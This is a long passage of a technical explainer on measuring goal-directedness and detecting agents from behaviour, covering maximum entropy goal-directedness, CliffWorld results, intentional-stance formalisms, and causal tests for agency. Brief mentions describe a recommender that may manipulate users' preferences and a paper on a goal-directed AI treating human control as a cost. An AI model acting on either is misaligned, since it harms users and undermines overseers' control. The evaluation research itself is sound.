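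For the 80% mouse, if β starts at 0, the model moves at random and has an average utility of 0, while the mouse has 0.6. If the observer adds the full difference in average utility to β at each step, β goes to 0.60, then 0.66, then 0.68, and settles at 0.69. The fit has only one peak as β varies, so the search can't get stuck at a worse one. If the system acts perfectly, β keeps growing, but the score approaches a finite limit.

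β depends only on average utility, so two equally successful systems get the same score. The mouse that favours the right-hand side also scores 0.19, although a table of how it behaves on each side would predict it 0.36 nats better than chance. MEG doesn't count the difference because the goal doesn't account for the mouse's bias.

Often the observer doesn't know the goal, as in MacDermott and colleagues' example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. The observer can still list the variables the goal might concern and take the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the observer has three cases to check: wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it and not caring. With more variables, a neural network can represent the utility function, and the algorithm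 adjusts the network along with β. This search can miss the best utility function, so its result is a lower bound on the highest score.

### Rescaling, powerlessness and deliberate failure

Utility has no natural unit, so a measure of goal-directedness shouldn't change when someone doubles every utility. If the observer fixed β at 1, the mouse that always finds the cheese would have an average log probability of −0.13, and doubling the utilities would raise this to −0.018 even though the mouse behaves the same way. With MEG, doubling the utilities halves the best-fitting β, so the predictions stay the same. Adding a constant to every utility also changes nothing, because it raises the value of all the actions equally.

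A goal that the system can't influence scores zero. If the supposed goal is for it to rain, every policy the mouse could follow has the same expected utility, and the most random of these policies chooses every action with equal probability. The model therefore predicts the mouse's actions no better than chance.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always finds it. The best β for this mouse is negative, so the model predicts the worst action. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that their score measures how unlikely a level of performance is to come about by accident, and that failing every time takes as much control as succeeding. They add that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative when the system does worse than chance. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different score, which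 compares a system's performance with the best it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 is full goal-directedness, 0 is random performance and negative values are worse than random.

The unsigned version seems right for agent detection, since a chess program that loses on purpose is as much an agent as one that tries to win. But a system can then score high for a goal it works against, so the observer should also report the sign of β.

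The highest possible score is the sum of ln *n* over all the decisions, where *n* is the number of options at each one. A system reaches it by following the only optimal policy, or the only worst one. The maximum is 0.69 nats for one choice between left and right, and 6.9 nats for ten such choices. A higher score in a longer task may therefore only reflect more opportunities to collect evidence.

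### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind carries it one extra square upwards with probability 0.3. Each step on the goal square is worth +10, each step on a cliff square −10, and each step anywhere else −1. They scored each policy twice, once for this known reward and once using a small neural network to search for the utility function over squares that gave the highest score.

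One experiment mixed mistakes into an optimal policy at a rate ε between 0.1 and 0.9.

| Error rate ε | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random. Suppose ε is the total probability of the three wrong moves. Then 27 separate choices among four moves would give 25.7, 18.0 and 12.0 nats for the first three rows, which is close to the unknown-goal scores. If so, ε = 0.75 is uniform guessing, and at ε = 0.9 the system picks the best moves less often than chance, which would explain why the known-goal score rises slightly in the last row.

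The known-goal score is much harder to explain. An optimal policy scores 37.8, so a 10% error rate removes 94% of the score, while the unknown-goal score falls by only about a quarter. MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss the difference, but the cliff may be responsible. A Boltzmann-rational model assigns much lower probability to serious mistakes than to minor ones, whereas these policies move towards the cliff by mistake as often as they make harmless errors. To allow for those moves, β has to be so low that the model predicts almost everything else badly. The neural network can avoid this problem because its utilities can make all the mistakes about equally bad. Whatever the reason, a low score for a known goal is poor evidence that a system isn't pursuing it, since this policy chose the best move nine times out of ten.

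The other experiment made the goal easier by enlarging the goal region from one square to as many as four squares along the top row and the last column. The system followed an optimal policy for each version.

| Length of goal region | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

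When a goal is easier, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that the system was trying. In a single choice among four moves, picking the best move scores ln 4, or 1.39 nats, if no other move is as good, but 0.69 nats if two moves tie for best. The known-goal score halves from one square to three, then rises slightly at four.

The unknown-goal score stays high because the system always heads for the nearest part of the goal region. A utility function that rewards only the squares in that part is harder to satisfy than the real reward, so it predicts the system's moves more precisely. With one goal square, the network should have been able to find the real reward and score at least 37.8, but it averaged 34.3.

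### Chance is a weak rival

A high MEG score is evidence against luck but not against a mechanism. The mouse that always finds the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69 even if it relies on only two reflexes, "smell on the left, go left" and "smell on the right, go right". A working thermostat also scores 0.69 per reading if too-cold and too-warm readings are equally common, although its agent and device models were exactly tied.

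The triangle that ran in circles is a harder case, because the device model was clearly better there. Suppose the triangle circles a block of four squares for 25 steps, and an observer who doesn't know its goal tries a utility function that rewards being on those squares. At each step, two of the four possible moves keep the triangle inside the block, so the goal scores ln 2 per step, or 17.3 nats in total, which is half the maximum. But the rule "always turn the same way" predicts every move and scores the full 34.7 nats. An observer who saw only the MEG score might mistake the triangle for an agent whose goal is to stay in one place.

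The agent-device posterior compares agent models with device models, which the MEG score does not. An observer could make a similar comparison by subtracting the best device model's gain over chance from the MEG score. The result would then depend on which device models the observer included, and MEG was meant to avoid that choice.

The system's usual behaviour is a stronger baseline than chance. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) ask when a group acts like a single agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each country voting on how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as an agent with one utility function. Their baseline predicted no change in pollution.

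| Voting method | Error of agent model | Error of baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method, voters pay for the cost their votes impose on others, and under random dictatorship one citizen decides for the whole country. The agent model predicts a country ruled by a random dictator less well than a baseline that assumes nothing changes. Comparison with this baseline can therefore count against agency, whereas MEG can never be negative. The no-change baseline still isn't the best possible device model. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network to translate the citizens' preferences into national ones, and the natural alternative would be a similar network that predicts pollution directly, without a national utility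 function.

### Which variables the observer measures

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends heavily on which variables the supposed goal is about. If the goal can concern the system's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards doing exactly what the system does. They therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would reveal little. If the observer leaves out the variable that the system cares about, the score can be misleadingly low. Recording a variable in more or less detail can also change the score. For these reasons, they describe MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and say that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

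Adding variables can raise the unknown-goal score but never lower it, because every utility function that was available before is still available. In Orseau and colleagues' calculation, a longer list of goals lowered the weight of each one, but MEG takes the best goal on the list without penalising the list's length. MacDermott and colleagues rely on the observer to choose variables that exclude the system's actions, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative.

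One theorem about MEG concerns intermediate steps towards a goal. Suppose a mouse pulls one of two levers, the right one opens a box of cheese, and nothing else affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. Then the mouse must score at least as high for opening the box as for getting the cheese. More generally, if some intermediate variables carry all the information linking a system's decisions to a later outcome, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. This helps with detection, because an agent with plans for next week will already be detectable from its effects on tomorrow. But it also means we can't use MEG to determine whether the mouse wants the cheese or just wants to open the box.

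### Which situations the system visits

The average in the formula covers only the situations that the system's own policy leads to. Suppose two mice follow the same rule everywhere except at a fork near the start, where one goes left and the other right. The left branch leads to a maze where either mouse would take the only path to some cheese, choosing correctly between two directions 20 times. The right branch leads to an empty room where either would wander at random. The mouse that goes left scores about 14 nats for seeking cheese and the other scores almost nothing, though their policies differ in a single choice. MacDermott and colleagues point out that such differences in score can be arbitrarily large.

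A supposed goal can also predict well only because it happened to coincide with the real one. If cheese always came in yellow wrappers, a mouse looking for yellow things would score the same as a mouse looking for cheese. Scoring the system in changed surroundings might separate the two goals, but MacDermott and colleagues leave this test to future work. In any case, a recording can replace access to the system's policy but not to its surroundings, because soft value iteration requires knowing where actions the system didn't take would have led.

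Knowing a system's goal doesn't guarantee good predictions in new situations, because its behaviour also depends on its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly what each one does. Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI prefers treatment 1. If the patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure, two models of the world that agree on everything observed so far can disagree about how well the treatments will work. In one, treatment 1 will work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 will work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An observer who knows that the AI wants to cure people, and that it always picks what it believes is best, still can't tell which treatment it will choose. In other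 cases the observer can rule out some actions, and this tends to be easier when the new condition was already common in the old data.

### No cheese, a black hole and two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard test MEG on variations of the mouse example. In the simplest, there is no cheese, so every way of moving is equally good for getting it, and wandering looks the same as pursuit. They conclude that the definition makes any system goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. But the formula gives the opposite result, because it scores all these policies zero. They reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest possible score in that grid, so it can't show that the mouse isn't goal-directed. That is true, but the reply treats MEG as a fraction of the best possible score, whereas MEG measures evidence, and the mouse's movements in this grid can't provide any.

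The example does show a different weakness, because a hungry mouse searching an empty grid wants cheese but scores zero for that goal. The observer could find its purpose only by measuring something else, such as how much of the grid it explores. A system that tries hard but performs no better than chance will also score zero. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gives this confusion of ability with purpose as one reason to look inside a model as well as at its behaviour.

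In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. The theorem about powerlessness applies if the goal is to end up in the black hole, because the proof needs only that every policy has the same expected utility. Rajcic and Søgaard think it may not apply, because the mouse's choices lead to different states on the way. If the goal also concerns how soon the mouse falls in, its choices affect the expected utility and the score can be positive. The result therefore depends on how the observer describes the outcome, as Rajcic and Søgaard say, but each description gives a clear result.

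MEG is less able to answer their questions about how specific a goal is, such as whether the mouse would be satisfied with legal ownership of the cheese. With only one piece of cheese in the grid, the goals of getting "this piece" and "any piece" score the same. When the behaviour distinguishes them, taking the maximum favours the narrower goal. In CliffWorld, for example, the network's utility function favoured the nearest goal squares over the whole region that the system had been optimised for. An observer who only wants to detect an agent can accept this, but shouldn't read the highest-scoring utility function as a description of what the system wants.

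In Rajcic and Søgaard's last variation, two mice smell the cheese, observe each other's decisions and move simultaneously. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which MEG's formulas don't allow. They argue that methods from game theory can handle such cases only with strong assumptions and an amount of computation that grows exponentially.

Part of this problem comes from the set-up, since a mouse can't see a decision that the other mouse hasn't yet made. If each mouse reacts to the other's previous move, the loop disappears once the observer draws each time step separately. The observer can then score one mouse by treating the other mouse's policy, including any bluffing, as part of the surroundings. This requires knowing how the other mouse would respond to moves that never happened, but not how two perfectly rational mice would play. The score will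 change if the other mouse learns a new strategy. Jørgensen and colleagues go further by modelling several agents at once, with each agent's policy responding to the others'.

### Whether the score can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard argue from these cases and from Dennett's own position that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If the intentional stance is only one way of explaining a system, several interpretations can be equally valid as long as each predicts well. Treating a score for one of them as a property of the system would bring back the inner goals that the stance was supposed to do without.

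They don't think looking inside the system would help. In a small experiment, they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than guessing. This is weak evidence, because raw weights are hard to classify when very different sets of them can compute the same function. Xu and Rivera, whose method they were criticizing, had looked at the networks' internal activity instead of their weights.

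*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on why a goal-directed AI might treat human control as a cost, answers the worry about interpretation by saying that MEG makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate goals. This seems right, and it concedes most of what Rajcic and Søgaard claim. They accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. The policy for the largest goal region in CliffWorld scores 18.9 for the reward it was built to maximise and 35.4 for a utility function that a neural network found afterwards. Anyone who repeats the calculation should get much the same two numbers, but each measures the system's goal-directedness only with respect to that particular goal.

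## Checking that the agent reading is not trivial or arbitrary

Suppose a toy robot moves between three rooms and always turns left in the kitchen, right in the hall and left in the bedroom. An observer who wants to treat it as an agent can write a utility function that assigns 1 to the turn the robot takes in each room and 0 to the other turn.

| Room | What the robot does | Utility of left | Utility of right |
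|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Left | 1 | 0 |
| Hall | Right | 0 | 1 |
| Bedroom | Left | 1 | 0 |

With this utility function the robot behaves perfectly, because no other turn would earn more in any room. There are 2³ = 8 ways to assign a turn to each room, and the observer can write a matching utility function for each. Finding a utility function that the robot maximises is therefore no evidence that it has a goal. Grace (2021) illustrates this triviality problem with a creature that just twitches on the ground, whose utility function could return 1 for whatever it does. Grace is discussing an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who concludes that maximising some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. Xu and Rivera point out that a utility function can be written this way for any behaviour once utility can depend on the history of the system's actions.

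A constant utility function also fits any behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that it makes no false predictions, but only because its predictions are empty. They therefore count something as a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the mechanisms around it. This condition excludes the utility function constructed to fit the robot's three turns, which prescribes the same turns whatever happens elsewhere. It doesn't exclude the constant function, because a robot that changed its turns for no reason would still be optimal under it.

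### A reading for every system

McGregor and colleagues worked out how far the problem extends. They describe a system by its policy, which gives the probability of each action after any history of inputs. They then pair the policy with a *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment that takes in the actions and produces sensor values and a success signal. The system never receives the success signal. Its supposed goal is to make success happen at least once, and its policy is optimal if no other policy is more likely to achieve this. An observer may then say that the system believes it is in the imagined environment and is trying to succeed there.

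The imagined environment doesn't have to resemble the real one. In the triangle experiment, the planner used the true map, but here the observer chooses the goal and the beliefs together. A robot that drives into a wall all day could be acting optimally for an imagined house with a door there.

Every policy has at least one permissible reading. In an environment where success never occurs, all policies have zero probability of success, so all of them are optimal. A reading that makes one policy the only optimal one is harder to find. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* proves that such a reading exists for exactly the deterministic policies, which never choose at random.

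For a deterministic policy, the proof constructs an environment that tests whether a system follows it. At each step, success comes with probability 3/4 as long as the system has followed the policy exactly so far. After one wrong action, there are no further successes. A system that always complies is certain to succeed eventually. One that gets its first action wrong succeeds with probability 3/4, because the first success signal arrives before the mistake takes effect. One that gets its second action wrong succeeds with probability 1 − (1/4)² = 15/16. A first mistake at the tenth step lowers the probability of success by less than one in a million, but the system still does worse than one that always complies. On this reading, the toy robot believes that it must turn left, right and left in the three rooms or lose all further hope of success.

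No environment can single out a random policy in this way. Suppose a mouse tosses a coin once and then goes either always left or always right. Its probability of success is the average of the probabilities for those two policies, so at least one of them does at least as well as the coin toss.

The result changes if the system's abilities are limited. The companion paper adapts a classic puzzle about an absent-minded driver who needs to leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits but can't remember having passed any. The driver therefore has to drive on with the same probability, *p*, at every exit, and succeeds with probability p(1 − p). This is highest when *p* is ½, so the only best policy for a driver with no memory is to toss a coin at each exit, which works a quarter of the time. An observer who assumed the driver had a perfect memory would count some of the coin tosses as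 mistakes.

### Acting as if success has not come yet

A system's supposed beliefs also have to change as it receives information. In ordinary *Bayesian filtering*, an observer updates beliefs about a changing situation after each new signal. McGregor and colleagues found that their framework requires *value-laden filtering*, in which each update also assumes that success has not yet happened, even if it has.

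Suppose someone has to get a form to an office tonight and has already emailed it, but gets no confirmation. The office's email works with probability 0.9. The office turns couriers away while its email works, but a courier can deliver the form if the email is down. Emailing again leaves the probability of success at 0.9, because a second email would arrive only if the first one did. Sending a courier raises it to 1. The courier is the better choice even though the email probably works, because the second attempt matters only if the first one failed. McGregor and colleagues give an abstract example with this structure and the same probability.

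The sender acts as though the email were certainly down. An observer might instead update the sender's beliefs in the ordinary way and then ask which action is most likely to produce a success from now on. This observer would predict a second email, which has a 0.9 chance of getting through, compared with 0.1 for a courier. Sending a courier would then look like a mistake and count against the agent model, even though the only mistake was in how the observer wrote the model.

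The observer can also predict the courier with ordinary updating by building the one-success limit into the imagined environment, so that nothing after the first success counts as another. The observer then has two accounts of the same behaviour. Either the sender treats the email as down, or the sender thinks it probably works but sees nothing to gain from using it again.

Value-laden filtering doesn't work for every limited system. If the absent-minded driver could update on having passed one exit, the driver would always leave at the next one. But the driver has no way to store the update, and so still tosses a coin.

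### Can agents and devices be told apart in principle?

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* uses these results to question whether agents can be distinguished from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues tried. If every deterministic system is the unique best solution to some imagined problem, then optimal behaviour has no special feature for an observer to look for.

A defender of the Bayesian test can accept the theorem and still reject this conclusion. The theorem shows that a reading exists, but the result of Bayes' rule also depends on the reading's prior probability. Describing an environment that tests for a policy requires describing the policy. For the toy robot, this takes the same 3 bits as its table, plus the bits needed to describe the test. For the triangle, with its 24 situations, it takes at least 48 bits, compared with 2 for naming a balloon. Kosoy's measure penalises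 contrived goals for much the same reason.

This defence works only if the observer imposes the penalty. Suppose the devices are deterministic tables, and the observer gives half of the agent class's weight to ordinary goals and the other half to contrived goals, one for each table and in the same proportions. The contrived half then predicts any record exactly as well as the device class does. If A and D are the probabilities that the agent and device classes give the data,

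A ≥ D/2

With equal priors for the two classes, the probability of an agent can therefore never fall below 1/3, even for the triangle running in circles. If the contrived goals together had a millionth of the weight, this floor would drop to about one in a million. Including contrived goals at most halves the odds for a real agent, which does little harm to detection, but it can make a device impossible to recognise.

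Part of the doubt remains, because an observer can write both classes so that each contains every deterministic policy, and the result then depends entirely on how the prior weight is spread within them. Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative, and a defender shouldn't claim more. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. It identifies the permissible readings but can't rank them. They suspect that it is rarely if ever useful to explain a real agent by a belief that it must act exactly as it does, and that studying systems with limited memory or computing power might provide a way to rank readings.

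### Matching beliefs to internal states

Another way to restrict the readings is to look inside the system. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) assumes that the observer knows how the system's internal state changes. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden and the agent learns about it from imperfect signals. The observer assigns a belief about the hidden part to each internal state. When an input moves the system to a new internal state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one Bayes' rule gives. The system's output must also be the best action for its current belief and supposed goal. Biehl and Virgo use this consistency test instead of comparing how well different stances predict.

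Their example is a machine that stores a number between 0 and 1, which the observer interprets as the probability that a hidden state is 1 rather than 2. The machine gives output 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. Suppose the number is 0, so the machine is supposedly certain that the hidden state is 2. After output 1, the next hidden state is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Input 1 then arrives with probability 1/5 if it is 1 and 3/5 if it is 2. When input 1 does arrive, the probability of hidden state 1 should be

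(½ × 1/5) / (½ × 1/5 + ½ × 3/5) = 1/4

The machine's own rule does change its number from 0 to 0.25. A machine that changed it to 0.5 would give the same next output but fail the test for this reading.

The machine's outputs are optimal only if the payoffs printed as rewards are actually costs. For example, when its number is 1, it gives output 2, which has a payoff of 0, rather than output 1, which has a payoff of 4.

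The test requires the beliefs to be consistent but not correct, so a machine can pass even if its surroundings are nothing like what it supposedly believes. The test is otherwise very strict because it requires exact Bayesian updating, which would exclude people and animals that update only approximately.

Even so, the test accepts trivial readings. The observer can imagine that the world contains a hidden copy of the machine's internal state, which changes by the same rule in response to the same inputs, and that the machine's goal is to give whatever output goes with the copy's current state. The machine's belief about the copy is then always right and its output is always optimal, so any deterministic machine passes. Examining a system's internal state can therefore rule out a particular account of what it believes, but the observer still has to penalise contrived accounts.

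### A model supplied by the observer

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim in which the observer attributes the model to the regulator. Looking for a model in this sense is therefore not the more objective test of agency that the original claim seems to offer.

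The observer first chooses which combined states of the regulator and its surroundings are good, such as all those with a room temperature between 19 and 25 °C. The regulator is good if there is a *regulating set*, a non-empty collection of good states that the combined system never leaves once inside. The theorem is that the observer can then always attribute consistent beliefs to the regulator. In a given internal state, the regulator believes that its surroundings are in one of the conditions paired with that state in the regulating set. These beliefs specify which conditions are possible, but not how probable each one is.

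Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. A thermostat switches the heater off at 23 °C and on at 20 °C. Its sensor reports only whether the temperature has reached the upper limit, has reached the lower limit, or is in between.

| Heater | Temperatures the thermostat supposedly considers possible |
|---|---|
| On | 20, 21 or 22 °C |
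| Off | 21, 22 or 23 °C |

If the heater is on, the temperature one step later must be 21, 22 or 23 °C. A report that the temperature has reached the upper limit leaves only 23 °C. The thermostat then switches off, and its new state stands for the wider range of 21 to 23 °C. Virgo and colleagues allow beliefs to become vaguer like this, because a regulator can forget information it doesn't need. But an update can't exclude a temperature that is still possible.

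A doorstop also satisfies the theorem. It has only one internal state, so its supposed belief about its surroundings never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, and say that taking the doorstop's model seriously isn't necessarily a good idea. They conclude that the observer has to choose where the system ends, what it is trying to do and how it is supposed to do it. To reduce the observer's role, they suggest, among other things, scoring these choices numerically, as model comparison does. An agent model wouldn't improve predictions of the doorstop's behavior, since "it stays where it is" already predicts everything it does.

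### Any goal fits with a suitable planner

The readings so far assume that the system is good at getting what it wants, within its limits. People often aren't, so an observer who wants to learn their goals also has to infer their planner, which turns goals into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. The toy robot's behavior is therefore consistent with wanting to reach the bedroom, wanting to avoid it, or wanting something unrelated, depending on which planner we assume it has.

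Armstrong and Mindermann use three degenerate pairs of planner and reward function to show that simplicity doesn't exclude such readings, though it seems like a natural way to do so. This table shows how each pair describes the toy robot.

| Planner | Reward function | What the robot supposedly wants |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces this policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing |
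| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the turn it takes, 0 for the other | To make exactly these turns |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the turn it takes, 0 for the other | To avoid these turns, which it always makes |

The argument compares shortest descriptions. Running a planner on a reward function produces the policy, so any pair that fits the policy π already contains a description of it:

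K(π) ≤ K(planner, reward) + a small constant

Each degenerate pair is just the policy with a short wrapper, so the reverse also holds for these pairs:

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + a small constant

The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits. If each constant were 20 bits and the shortest sensible pair took 1,000 bits, the degenerate pairs would take at most 1,040. This assumes a programming language in which the wrappers are short. An observer could design a language that gives the sensible pair a one-digit name, but that would be choosing the answer in advance.

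Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible pair is probably much longer than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A complete policy includes what each person would pay in every case, but it doesn't separate their preferences from their mistakes. A sensible pair has to separate them for every bias, which takes extra information. People's judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and the same person's can change. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but the result about the degenerate pairs doesn't depend on it.

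Reversing the reward function in any sensible pair, and making the planner minimise reward instead of maximising it, gives a pair of almost the same length that produces the same behaviour. A simplicity prior therefore can't distinguish someone who wants money and is fairly good at getting it from someone who hates money and is very bad at avoiding it. The costs printed as rewards in Biehl and Virgo's example are a small case of the same ambiguity.

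Penalising computing time doesn't help, because the indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex doesn't help either, since the observer can combine an indifferent planner for some situations with a greedy one for others. Observing more behaviour can't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy.

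Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add *normative assumptions* about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They think people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want. One possible source of these assumptions is the way an agent reaches a decision. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand that Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and trust the odds, or she may want Bob to win so that he will like her, and trust his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. An observer who knew whether she reasoned from the cards or from Bob's manner could tell which she wanted, but only if the observer could identify which parts of her reasoning represented the cards and which represented his manner.

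### What is left of the verdict

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a system's goal can't be inferred from its behaviour without assuming something about its planner. The triangle experiment already included such an assumption, that the planner heads for a balloon and makes mistakes at some rate. A different planner could produce the same path from a hatred of balloons. This doesn't change the score, but it limits what we can conclude from it. We can conclude that the triangle behaves like a fairly competent seeker of one of the four balloons, but not that it wants the balloon.

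The degenerate pairs also need not overturn a verdict based on compression. In the 16 × 16 grid, a planner and a target cell took 158 bits to describe, compared with 512 for a table of moves. Suppose there is no shorter description of the policy. The degenerate pairs can then match this length only by using the same 158-bit description, so they contain the same search for shortest routes to the same cell. An "indifferent" planner would still calculate those routes while ignoring its official reward. The observer can relabel the target as hated or irrelevant, but can't remove it without using a longer description.

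However, the indifferent pair is really just a device, because its reward function has no effect. The agent model is therefore clearly ahead only if the observer excludes such devices or penalises their computing time heavily enough.

The remaining ambiguity matters more for helping a system than for predicting it. Every pair that fits the policy makes the same predictions, so an observer who only wants to predict the system can use any of them, but one who wants to help it can't. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result showing that, without assumptions about the planner, any action a helper takes could be at least half as bad for the person's real goal as the worst possible action.

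### Checks before accepting an agent model

An observer can avoid most contrived goals by writing down the candidate goals, beliefs and planners before looking at the record. The goals should concern outcomes outside the system, which is why MacDermott and colleagues exclude the system's own actions. This restriction isn't enough if a goal can depend on an entire path, because "visit exactly these cells in this order" is just as contrived as a reward for each move. If the observer thinks of a goal only after seeing the behaviour, they should estimate how many other goals they would have been equally willing to try. Choosing one of 1,000 goals takes 10 bits, which would cancel the 9.9-bit lead from the triangle's walk to the magenta balloon.

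The next check is to keep the chosen goal fixed and score it on new data. Suppose the observer puts the triangle in cells it has never visited and records 50 moves. A utility function that rewards only the moves in the old record doesn't favour any move in the new cells, so encoding the 50 moves takes 100 bits. If each cell has one best move and the triangle takes it 90% of the time, a balloon-seeking model with a 10% error rate encodes the moves in about 31 bits. The observer has to score the device model on the same moves, because a rule such as "keep going until there is a wall" also applies in new cells.

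New data can't separate readings that predict the same action in every situation. The observer should therefore report the best reading, its closest rivals (including those with a different goal, different beliefs or a different planner) and the score of the best device model. Conclusions shared by the leading readings are safer to rely on than the details of any one of them. For example, someone watching the sender of the form can conclude that the sender is trying to get it to the office without deciding whether the sender thinks the email is down.

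It is also worth repeating the calculation with another reasonable planner, such as a Boltzmann-rational one instead of an ε-greedy one. If the path counts as an agent's under one planner but a device's under the other, the observer should report both results and treat the question as open.

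## Testing whether behaviour adapts when its consequences change

If a rock falls into a pipe and happens to be exactly the right size to block it, an observer who assumes the rock is there to stop the water can predict its size perfectly. But the fit is an accident, and in a wider pipe the rock would be the same size and let the water through.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. Their full paper, *Discovering Agents*, turns the definition into a series of experiments.

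### Changing the ice and the cheese

The experiments use *causal graphs*, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. An arrow goes from A to B if intervening on A can change B while everything else stays fixed. A barometer's needle often falls before rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't make it rain, so there is no arrow from the needle to the rain.

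Kenton and colleagues describe a mouse on the middle square of a row of three. The mouse chooses left or right, which affects where it ends up, and its position affects whether it gets some cheese. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

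Each of the three variables also has a *mechanism variable*, which determines how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the position is *p*, the mechanism for getting the cheese is *q*, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. If someone moves the cheese once, after the mouse has chosen, the mouse can't respond. To intervene on the mechanism for getting the cheese, the experimenter has to change *q* for every trial and give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change.

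A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. The experimenter can now change each parameter.

| Setting | *p* | *q* | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
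| Ice usually reverses the choice | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Both changes | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese slightly more often on the right | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |

A mouse that wants cheese will start going left if either parameter changes enough. A toy mouse that always goes right behaves identically in the original setting but won't adapt. An experimenter can tell them apart only by making a change that reverses which choice is better. The change in the last row doesn't do this, so both mice keep going right.

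The real mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it wants only the cheese. The experimenter can show this by handing out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to care how slippery the ice is, so its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. The experimenter can also move the mouse to a random square, whatever it chooses. The mouse then has no reason to respond to where the cheese is, which shows that it had been responding because its choice affected where it ended up.

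*Discovering Agents* calls the link from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's decision rule *terminal*. The link doesn't depend on what getting the cheese leads to, but it disappears when the mouse's choice has no effects. A terminal link points from a goal to a decision.

### From experiments to a diagram of agents

Three algorithms make this procedure general:

1. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold all the others fixed, change one and see whether the other responds. Then remove the effects of each variable in turn to find which links between mechanisms are terminal.
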